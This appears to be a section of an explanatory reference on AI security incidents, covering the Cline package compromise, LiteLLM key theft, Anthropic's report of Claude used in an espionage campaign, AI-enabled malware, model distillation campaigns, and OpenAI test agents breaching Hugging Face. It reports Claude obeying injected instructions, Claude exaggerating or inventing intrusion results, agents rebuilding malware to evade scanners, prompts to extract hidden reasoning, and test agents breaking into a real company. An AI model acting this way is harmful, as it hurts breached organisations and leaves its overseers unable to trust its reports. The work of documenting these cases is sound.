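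Whether those users were harmed depends partly on how one views OpenClaw. Cline says it delivered "no malicious code" to anyone. OSV's *Malicious code in cline (npm)* (2026) lists the package as malicious, citing Amazon and GitHub, although GitHub's own description calls OpenClaw non-malicious. These positions are compatible if a script that installs an uninvited program counts as malicious whatever the program does. StepSecurity considered OpenClaw particularly dangerous to install, and an agent that can run commands does give later attackers something to exploit. But no one has reported that the attacker used any of the installed copies.

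Rizwan also says that nobody accessed or stole users' data. Cline could establish that the package contained no code for doing so, but it could not inspect every machine that had installed it. The AI Incident Database lists Cline, its users and software developers as allegedly harmed.

The release caused harm on this reference's scale, though apparently not much. People received software they had not agreed to, and Cline lost control of its own product for a morning. Whether the 28 January injection belongs at the same level depends on what Claude did with it, and the record of that is missing.

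### TeamPCP and the theft of keys from LiteLLM

Other attackers wanted credentials they could sell. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility in late March for a series of supply-chain compromises. Its targets included LiteLLM, the vulnerability scanner Trivy, and the security company Checkmarx.

TeamPCP got in through compromised PyPI packages and malicious pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). It then planted SANDCLOCK, a program that stole AWS keys, GitHub tokens and other secrets from the machines victims use to build their software. Google says the group made money from the stolen credentials by working with ransomware and extortion groups.

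Mandiant, Google's consultancy, responded to "numerous" incidents connected with this activity. Companies usually call in such a firm after they find signs of a break-in, so this is better evidence of real victims than a download count would be. But "numerous" covers the whole series of compromises, and Google does not say how many of the cases involved LiteLLM, how long its malicious versions were available or how many people downloaded them. Google's list of targets also names LiteLLM and its maker, BerriAI, separately, so a reader who counts the names will count one target twice.

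LiteLLM is an attractive target because a company that uses it stores keys for several AI providers in one place. A thief could sell those keys to the kind of reseller that Microsoft sued, or use the company's own models to look for sensitive files. Google raises the second possibility but reports no case of it. Google also says the compromise could expose many AI keys, but doesn't report how many it exposed.

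The same report covers malicious "skills", add-ons that give OpenClaw new abilities. Researchers at Google-owned VirusTotal drew attention to them in early February, and VirusTotal now scans every skill submitted to OpenClaw's public marketplace. Google does not say how many users installed a malicious skill.

Google concludes that attackers are targeting the software around AI models because the leading models "remain highly resilient to direct compromise". Google sells such a model, but the LiteLLM case fits its explanation, since TeamPCP didn't need to deceive a model to steal a key. The Cline case fits less well, because Khan tested Claude Opus 4.5, one of the leading models at the time, and it followed a stranger's instruction in every attempt.

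## Anthropic's report of an espionage campaign run with Claude

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had used Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. Almost all the public evidence comes from Anthropic's own records of what the group had Claude do. Outsiders had nothing to examine, whereas in the Cline case they had the malicious package, though no record of what the AI agent had done.

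### Thirty targets and a handful of break-ins

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the operation in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them. The report gives little detail about how the company detected the attack, except that it went on long enough to trigger detection. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

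CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opened by reporting that Anthropic claimed at least 30 breaches, which wrongly counts every target as breached.

The operators built software that divided an intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. They misled Claude about the purpose of the work. A person chose each target. Claude then looked for exposed services, searched them for weaknesses, and wrote and tested attack code. Once an operator approved, Claude entered the network, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. The software relied mostly on free tools that security testers also use. Anthropic thinks the group later handed its access to other teams.

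Claude worked with less human direction in this campaign than in the extortion case described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025), where a person directed the work throughout. But it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming to have credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

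These errors also matter when judging the report, because the logs include Claude's own accounts of its successes. Anthropic can't trust Claude's claim that a password worked any more than the operators could. Replies from a victim's systems would be better evidence, and confirmation from the victim would be better still. Anthropic says it "validated" the handful of intrusions but doesn't explain how.

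### What "80 to 90 per cent" measures

The report's most quoted claim is that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work on its own. Anthropic bases this estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. It gives no formula and does not say whether it counted requests, tasks or hours.

Anthropic's estimate that people contributed 10 to 20 per cent of the overall effort is probably not based on hours. In one of its two examples with timings, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing the work. In the other, Claude spends two to six hours on a database, and the person spends five to 20 minutes. If the short times are paired with each other and the long times with each other, the person accounts for about 3 to 5 per cent of the total time, well below Anthropic's estimate. The estimate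 may include work that the examples leave out.

The word "tactical" also excludes building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat-intelligence team, told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part and that people had to do it. He estimated that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without Claude. In an accompanying blog post, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. An operator who spends ten minutes deciding whether to break into a ministry does very little of the work, but the break-in would not happen without that decision.

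Anthropic also corrected the blog post the day after publishing it, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. The corrected rate is still too fast for a person at a keyboard, which supports the claim that software was driving the attack. But an ordinary script can work just as quickly, so the speed doesn't show how much Claude decided for itself.

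### What a developer can and cannot see

A model's developer can see the prompts, the account that sent them and the model's replies. When the model works as an agent, the developer can also see its tool calls (requests to run a program or open a page) and their results. A security firm investigating a break-in usually has none of this, and has to guess from a login or an unfamiliar file whether a model was involved.

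Attackers can reveal a lot about their operations in their prompts. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described an Iranian state-sponsored group that asked Gemini for help with a script. The script contained the domain of the group's control server and an encryption key, which Google used to disrupt the campaign.

| Question | Developer's records | Security firm's evidence from the victim |
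|---|---|---|
| What did the attacker ask the model to do? | The prompts themselves | Guesses from the style of the code |
| Did the attacker get in? | Whatever the agent's tools reported | Logins, altered files and network traffic |
| What happened after the model's part ended? | Usually nothing | Later activity, if the victim kept logs |
| Who was responsible? | Account details, addresses, working hours and language | Malware, servers and links to earlier break-ins |

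Account details can point to the wrong person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a French-speaking activist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys. The activist's requests seemed to come from the keys' owners and were mixed with the owners' own traffic.

Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it could see only the use of Claude, but it said, without offering evidence, that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models". Three months later Google published its own findings, and SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) reported no evidence so far that attackers were using agents widely. Google described most of what it saw as help for human operators. By May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group had a closer match, a suspected Chinese actor who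 used two AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform, so Anthropic may have been right.

### The grounds for blaming the Chinese state

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. The full report gives no grounds for this, but Klein gave CyberScoop several. The group's servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would probably want. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence he could not disclose.

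The overlap with known groups could be the strongest of these reasons, but outsiders can't assess it without knowing which servers and groups were involved. The working hours suggest people with office jobs in or near China's time zone, but a private contractor's staff would keep the same hours whether or not a government was paying the contractor.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, doubted that the campaign was purely espionage. She told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group could have used a private model that no American company would be monitoring, and suggested that the hackers wanted the US government to notice them. She may be right, but attackers often choose convenience over secrecy. A week earlier, Google had reported that actors linked to China, Iran and North Korea were using Gemini, and none of them seems to have wanted publicity.

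Anthropic's later work makes attribution look harder. In a September 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that sophistication had "stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation, because AI lets individuals do what once took a skilled team. One case in the report, GTG-10007, involved about 50 targets, including government agencies in several countries. Two of the operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. They may have been working for the state, and one had been an intern at a Chinese security company, but the choice of targets does not prove state direction, even if it resembles what a ministry would choose. In the same report, Anthropic attributes the 2025 campaign to a "suspected" state-sponsored group. It does not explain the softer wording, which may be accidental.

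### No indicators, no logs

The most common complaint about the GTG-1002 report was that it contained no indicators of compromise. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that it therefore had no "actionable intelligence", and that existing products could detect the techniques. Without such indicators, other organisations could not tell whether the same group had attacked them, according to *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

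Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. Without them, she wrote, nobody could tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done equally well. This is a better objection than Beaumont's point about familiar techniques, because Anthropic had never claimed that the techniques were new. Its claim was about whether people or AI carried them out, and only the logs can establish that.

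BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some critics went further, calling the account "made up" or accusing Anthropic of overstating it. Invention seems unlikely, because Anthropic says it notified authorities and affected organisations, any of which could have contradicted it. Overstatement is a fairer charge, given the claims of several "firsts" and the unexplained percentage. Anthropic also had something to gain, since the report ends by urging companies to use AI for defence and mentions that Anthropic's own investigators used Claude extensively. But publishing the report also meant disclosing that Claude had helped someone break into government agencies, which few companies would want to publicise.

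Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with it. This helps the recipients, but a small manufacturer that was not among them could not search its own records for the indicators.

Victims' privacy is a much stronger reason for withholding the logs than for withholding the addresses of the attackers' servers. The logs would contain maps of victims' networks, working passwords and stolen data, so publishing them could repeat the harm. A list of evidence such as server addresses might have been short, because free tools leave few distinctive files, but it would have given others something to check. Anthropic could also have let an outside investigator read the logs in confidence, but it mentions no such review.

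Anthropic is well placed to know that Claude acted on the group's instructions. But the claim that this harmed anyone still depends on the company's word, because no victim appears to have spoken publicly since and no other company appears to have published matching traces.

### Google's five families of malware

Eight days before Anthropic's announcement, Google had reported that attackers were "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". It listed five families, which differ more than that phrase suggests:

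| Family | Part played by AI | Google's status |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | A model writes commands for collecting documents | Observed in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | AI tools on the victim's machine search for secrets | Observed in operations |
| FRUITSHELL | Text in the code is meant to mislead AI security tools | Observed in operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini rewrites the code to avoid detection | Experimental |
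| PROMPTLOCK | A model writes the ransomware's scripts | Experimental |

PROMPTLOCK is the New York University prototype. FRUITSHELL, as Google describes it, contains prompts aimed at other people's models but does not query a model itself. PROMPTFLUX was unfinished. Its author had disabled the function that would have replaced its code, and Google found that the malware could not compromise a device. The other two families used a model during real attacks. One of them, QUIETVAULT, steals developers' tokens and uploads its findings to public GitHub repositories. Google's description of it closely matches the malware in the Nx packages.

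The critics had good reason to call much of this experimental, but some exaggerated. The headline of Ars Technica's *5 AI-developed malware families analyzed by Google fail to work* (2025) is wrong about PROMPTSTEAL, which Russia's APT28 used against Ukraine. Google isn't the only source for this, since Ukraine's national computer emergency team had reported the same malware under the name LAMEHUG. The headline also calls the malware "AI-developed", whereas Google said that it used AI while running.

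Experts quoted by Assured Intelligence (2025) were more specific. Tony Gee argued that PROMPTFLUX doesn't work because Gemini lacks knowledge of how to evade antivirus software. Martin Kraemer, of the security company KnowBe4, expected PROMPTLOCK and QUIETVAULT to have little or no effect on defenders, since more than a third of leading scanners detected PROMPTLOCK and more than half detected QUIETVAULT. But many scanners still missed each program, and a company normally relies on only one or two, so these figures are less reassuring than he suggests. They also don't measure how many scanners would have caught QUIETVAULT on the day its operators released it.

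By May 2026 Google had reported a more capable example, PROMPTSPY, a program that gives an attacker control of an Android phone. It sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen, and Gemini returns the place to tap or swipe. ESET, which found the program first, reported that it used these responses to stop the phone from closing it. Google's examination suggested that its developers had designed it for other tasks too. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it and found no copies in its app store, but did not say how many victims there were.

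### The exploit that Google believes AI helped to make

In the same report, Google described finding criminals with an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Google concluded that they had developed the exploit with AI. It was a Python script for bypassing two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular web-based administration tool. An attacker would still have needed a valid username and password.

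Google states "high confidence" that the criminals used a model both to find the flaw and to turn it into an attack. Most of its evidence concerns the script:

- It contained an abundance of explanatory notes of the kind found in teaching material.
- One note gave the flaw a severity score that nobody had issued.
- The layout was unusually tidy, with detailed help menus and a neat set of definitions for coloured text.

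The invented score is the most persuasive detail because an unknown flaw has no official score, and a criminal writing a private tool has little reason to make one up. Language models often fill in such details. Careful programmers also write notes and help menus, but all these features together make it likely that a model wrote much of the script.

They don't show that a model found the flaw, because the script would look the same if a person had found it and then asked a model to write the code. Google's argument that a model found it is based on the type of flaw. The software's developer had written an exception to the second check that contradicted the rule the check was meant to enforce. Google argues that models are good at noticing such contradictions, while conventional scanners look for crashes and unsafe handling of data. This makes discovery by a model plausible, but people also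 find logic errors by reading code.

The two judgements deserve separate confidence ratings, high for the writing and lower for the discovery. Microsoft was more cautious about similar evidence two months later. It found a password-stealing program with full explanatory comments and a consistent style, and wrote only that its author "might have" used AI.

The prompts could settle the question, but Google does not think the criminals used Gemini, so another developer may have the prompts without knowing what they led to. Google also did not name the affected software, which makes its reasoning hard to test. In its summary, Google describes a criminal "using" the exploit, but in the next sentence it writes that the criminal "planned" to use it on a large scale and that Google may have prevented this. By that account, the exploit and the people who held it were real, but there is no public evidence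 that they had attacked anyone with it.

Ilia Kolochenko, chief executive of the security company ImmuniWeb, had dismissed Google's February report as "poorly orchestrated PR" for its AI. That criticism applies less to the zero-day finding, because Google was crediting someone else's model.

### A campaign seen from both sides

Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch*, published on 31 July 2026, included the kind of evidence that the GTG-1002 report had lacked. It listed domains, addresses and file hashes, and provided searches that other companies could run on their own records. The report describes attackers who tampered with guest Wi-Fi at hotels and other venues to send travellers to fake update pages that installed malware. Microsoft attributed the campaign to part of Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

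In September Anthropic reported on the same campaign. It had found that a Russian-speaking operator, part of a group it calls GTG-20006, was using Claude to build and run much of the operation. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents altered and rebuilt the malware until the product stopped detecting it. Microsoft had noticed the malware changing rapidly, but could not have seen the instructions behind the changes.

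In July, Microsoft was still investigating how the attackers had got into the Wi-Fi networks, but suspected that they had reached services shared by many venues. Anthropic reported that they had compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used administrators' credentials to redirect guests' traffic. The malware also links the two accounts. Microsoft found a program that installed itself as "Cloud Sync Service", and Anthropic's list of the group's tools includes one called CloudSyncSvc.

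The two accounts are not fully independent. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, and Anthropic describes its attribution as consistent with public reporting. But Microsoft drew on data from infected machines and network traffic, which Anthropic could not see in its logs, so the evidence of harm is much stronger than in GTG-1002.

Even so, it is less certain who ran the campaign than what they did. According to CPO Magazine, the security firm ReliaQuest had described a similar campaign linked to APT28, a Russian military intelligence group. Microsoft believes that the two groups use similar methods but operate separately. Press coverage also repeated the exaggeration from 2025. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* said that the campaign "hit" more than 20 government and defence organisations, but Anthropic's count includes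 organisations that appeared only in the group's planning.

### What the newer reports add

Anthropic's September report met some of the earlier objections. It lists indicators for several cases and, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, includes snippets of malicious code and prompts. Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones.

The company's broader figures have a different bias, because they cover only the accounts it caught. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3 per cent of them, about 560, had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. A request for malware is probably easier to recognise than a request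 for a polite email to an accounts department, so the share among all attackers could be quite different.

The September report also contains evidence on whether criminals have succeeded with prompt injection, which searches of web pages could not establish. Anthropic says that several actors used it to extract API keys from services built on LiteLLM. In a related case, a Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then disclosed keys for several providers' models. Anthropic does not make clear whether a model followed those instructions or ordinary software ran them.

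The criminal then switched to the stolen keys to continue attacking the company and others. Anthropic could observe this well because some of the work ran on its own models. The criminal went on to attack about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased version of Claude. Anthropic says every attempt to reach the model failed, but it has an interest in saying so, and only its own records can confirm it. The theft of the keys is easier to check in principle, because the company that lost them would have its own logs and bills, but Anthropic does not name that company.

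## Claims that rivals copied models by mass querying

A rival developer can train its own model on the answers of a model already on sale, without breaking into the company that made it. This is called model extraction or distillation. In 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all reported that others were doing this to their models.

### How one model learns from another

One model, called the teacher, gives answers, and another, called the student, learns from them. Software sends the teacher many questions, usually on subjects where the student is weak, and stores each answer with its question. The student's developer discards the poor answers, then trains the student on the rest until it tends to answer similar questions in a similar way.

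Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a small published case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A model trained this way can pick up selected skills from the original without becoming a full copy of it.

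A teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. Many teacher models write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer, and a student model learns more from those steps than from the answer alone. Developers therefore hide or summarise the reasoning, and some extraction attempts try to get the model to reveal it.

A single prompt is weak evidence of extraction. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) includes a sample prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any business user might type this, but it becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Identifying extraction therefore depends on patterns across accounts, which normally only the developer of the queried model can see.

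### Google's report: companies and researchers, not state hackers

On 12 February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by advanced persistent threat groups, which are skilled and usually state-backed hackers. But it had seen frequent model extraction attempts by private companies and researchers around the world.

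Google's statement about state-backed groups covers only groups that it tracks and activity that it observed. In the same report, Google describes how the Chinese group APT31 posed as a security researcher to get Gemini's help in planning attacks on American targets. Google evidently doesn't count deceiving a model in this way as a direct attack on it, so the statement would not conflict with Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, an espionage group that Anthropic says misled Claude. Google doesn't define "direct", but it probably means breaking into a company to steal trade secrets, which it contrasts with extraction.

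Google's main example is a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini show its full reasoning. Google infers from the wide variety of tasks in the prompts that somebody wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It says its systems detected the attack in real time, lowered the risk and protected the reasoning. It doesn't explain how they detected the campaign or how many answers the senders had already collected. Google has defences that can make a model trained on Gemini's answers perform worse, but it doesn't say whether it used them here.

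Google names no suspect and no student model. The prompts are good evidence that someone tried to obtain hidden reasoning, but the purpose of the prompts is an inference.

### Anthropic names three companies

Eleven days later, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed each campaign with high confidence, using internet addresses, server details and request metadata (information that accompanies a request apart from its text). In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services.

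| Company | Exchanges | Particular grounds for naming it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised accounts with shared payment methods; metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata and servers; timing that fitted its public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1 per cent. The case against MiniMax is also the most detailed. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, nearly half the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

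Metadata that leads to named employees could be strong evidence, but Anthropic doesn't reveal what the metadata was. Anthropic would also need to rule out employees who were using Claude for ordinary programming, and the content of the requests helps with that. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, had Claude grade answers against set criteria and write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which is useful mainly for training a model.

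The totals are harder to assess. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed extraction requests with those of unrelated customers. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists among the users of this market, which sells access at 70 to 90 per cent below official prices. The count of 16 million therefore depends on how well Anthropic separated one customer's requests from another's, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it did this.

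None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation.

### Larger totals, and a government advisory

In June Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, through more than 25,000 accounts. Its September report on misuse accused seven Chinese developers and gave totals for five of them. The periods differ so much that a daily average is a fairer comparison, taking "between May and July" to mean all three months:

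| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

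Moonshot's total was almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. The 14 days used for DeepSeek's rate may have been unusually busy.

The two totals for Alibaba are hard to reconcile. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter fell within the later period, at least 122 million remain for the eight weeks after 5 June. That averages about 2.2 million a day, compared with a peak that Anthropic puts at nearly 3 million. Either the campaign grew sharply or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba, but Anthropic doesn't say which.

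An "exchange" is also not always a training example. In one ten-day period, according to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as if its Kimi model had written them. Moonshot saved at least some of these for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges over ten days to clean up text it had already collected.

The US government made its own accusation that month. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six developers. Five are also in Anthropic's report, and the sixth is StepFun. The agencies judge that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. Their advisory is independent support only to the extent that the agencies had evidence beyond what American developers gave them.

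At least one passage needs correcting. The agencies write that DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and they date R1 to early 2025. But the 12 include GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. The original R1 can't have been trained on output from either, though the agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models.

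### OpenAI and Moonshot

Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused DeepSeek in early 2025 of "inappropriately" distilling OpenAI's models to train R1. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a letter to a House of Representatives committee, sent on 12 February 2026, in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing efforts to "free-ride" on American work.

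OpenAI later made the more specific claim that, on 24 and 25 July 2026, it saw 16,000 requests that followed a pattern for extracting hidden reasoning. They came from more than 4,000 users, an average of about four each at most, so a per-user limit would hardly have slowed them. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users and linked a core cluster to individuals associated with Moonshot. OpenAI could not tell whether one actor was behind all the activity.

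That attribution is more cautious than Anthropic's, since "individuals associated with" a company may not be acting for it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that the requests were "not necessarily successful". Still, two developers using separate records connected Moonshot with extraction, which is stronger evidence than either has alone. The American companies share threat information, however, which makes their findings less independent.

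Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model was made by distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Two months later, the US agencies stated that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's report from the same month mentions only one extraction case involving Fable, apparently an attempt that Zhipu abandoned. The report therefore doesn't corroborate the agencies' claim about Moonshot, though Moonshot could have bought Fable's answers from a reseller, or the agencies could have had other evidence.

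### What would prove that a rival trained on the answers

Query logs can show that someone collected a model's answers, but not what the collector did with them. Training records for the rival's model would show this, but the accused company holds those records.

Anthropic nevertheless states as fact that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It may have good evidence, because some developers apparently used Claude for the training work itself. SenseTime, for instance, had Claude write its distillation software and launch and monitor training runs. Sessions like these could show which data went into which model, but Anthropic has not published any that do.

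Outsiders can examine the student model if its developer offers it for download, as many Chinese developers do. A similar style, or a model that calls itself Claude, is weak evidence, because chatbot text is all over the web and any developer may have collected it. A planted error would be much stronger evidence. The US agencies advise developers who suspect extraction to subtly alter their models' answers to make them less useful. If a developer put a distinctive, harmless mistake only in those answers, lodged a record of it with a third party, and later found the same mistake in a rival's model, anyone could repeat the test. None of the three American developers appears to have published such a result.

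The closest thing to independent evidence is the Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. In one paper from April 2025, Alibaba researchers describe using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. The paper shows that Alibaba staff openly trained models on the output of American models, but it doesn't confirm that Alibaba later ran thousands of false accounts to query Claude.

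Sources also disagree about how much extraction helps. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data.

In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, OpenAI tested part of this question by training two copies of the same student model, one on a teacher model's exact reasoning and the other on the summaries that users normally see. According to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the copy trained on the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, it led only when both copies had the most computing power tested, and fell behind with less. Both copies learned from the teacher, so the experiment measures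 the extra value of hidden reasoning, not the value of distillation as a whole.

### Attack, fraud or breach of contract

Distillation is not illegal, as Khaleej Times notes, and American developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused the three Chinese companies of violating "corporate law", but Anthropic's post cites its terms of service and regional restrictions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models.

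Google calls extraction intellectual property theft, but says it uses legitimate access and doesn't threaten the confidentiality, availability or integrity of AI services, the three things security teams normally protect. By that description, extraction looks more like a commercial wrong than a security attack.

The single word "attack" covers conduct that differs a good deal:

- A company that pays openly for a model and trains a competitor on the answers has broken a contract.
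- Opening accounts with false identities and stolen cards or keys is fraud, whatever the questions are for.
- Tricking a model into revealing its hidden reasoning is closest to an attack on an AI system, because it defeats a control that the developer put there.
- A company that buys other people's conversations with Claude, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, may never send Claude a question to obtain them.

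The system acted on some attempts to obtain hidden reasoning, and Anthropic admits that a few techniques worked. In July, independent researchers showed that they could recover hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies have since closed the gaps.

If Anthropic's account is right, the clearest harm fell on people outside the dispute. Resellers used stolen cards and keys, as in the cases of stolen model access, and the owners may have had to pay. Customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek had private material, including live passwords for a Russian government database, sent to an American company without their knowledge. The harm to Anthropic, a lost lead over its competitors, is plausible but much harder to measure.

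### What each side has to gain

Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic has long supported restrictions on chip exports to China. In its February post, Anthropic argues that Chinese progress doesn't show the restrictions have failed, because that progress depends heavily on extraction. But the same evidence can also support the opposite conclusion, since restricting chips protects less than supporters hope if a developer can obtain much of a model's ability by querying it.

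American developers also argue that distilled models lack the teacher's safeguards, so criminals could use them for cyberattacks or biological weapons. This is a reasonable concern, but it applies to any capable model without safeguards, however it was trained. The argument is also convenient for companies facing cheaper competitors. But The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue by blocking these customers, which makes it less likely that the company invented the problem.

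Authors and publishers have accused the companies making these claims of training on their work without permission, which weakens the companies' allegations of theft. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) also cites a South China Morning Post claim that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as early training data. But Moonshot offers that model for download, so Thinking Machines would not have needed a false account to use it.

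Chinese developers have at least as much reason to deny the accusations. An admission would undermine their claims to have built strong models cheaply, and could expose them to sanctions, which US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in July would be "on the table". At a meeting that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no specific commitments. The Chinese government later rejected the American claims and threatened countermeasures. Uren writes that in June the US government held off putting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies on a trade blacklist, to avoid raising tensions.

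Developers now also have an interest in reporting that their defences work. In October Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed, on "early evidence", that new methods had cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. A 90 per cent cut lets out ten times as much data as a 99 per cent cut. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* describes the measure as the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers extract. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, and the figure would not include ordinary answers that a reseller saves and sells.

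OpenAI reported that the success rate of one kind of extraction fell from 54 per cent against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's own automated red-team testers made those attempts, so the figures don't measure how often requests from Moonshot or anyone else succeeded.

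## Security tests that reached real companies: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and copied credentials, private data and source code. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

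This breach is unusually well documented. The victim and the developer both published their findings, outside researchers read many of the developer's logs, and the agents left files where anyone could download them. For GTG-1002, outsiders had only Anthropic's description of its own logs.

### What Hugging Face knew on 16 July

The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, most of it over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it began with a malicious dataset that made one of the company's servers run the intruder's code. The intruder then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

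Hugging Face used a language model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Commercial models refused the work because the log was full of real attack commands and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from Zhipu, on its own machines.

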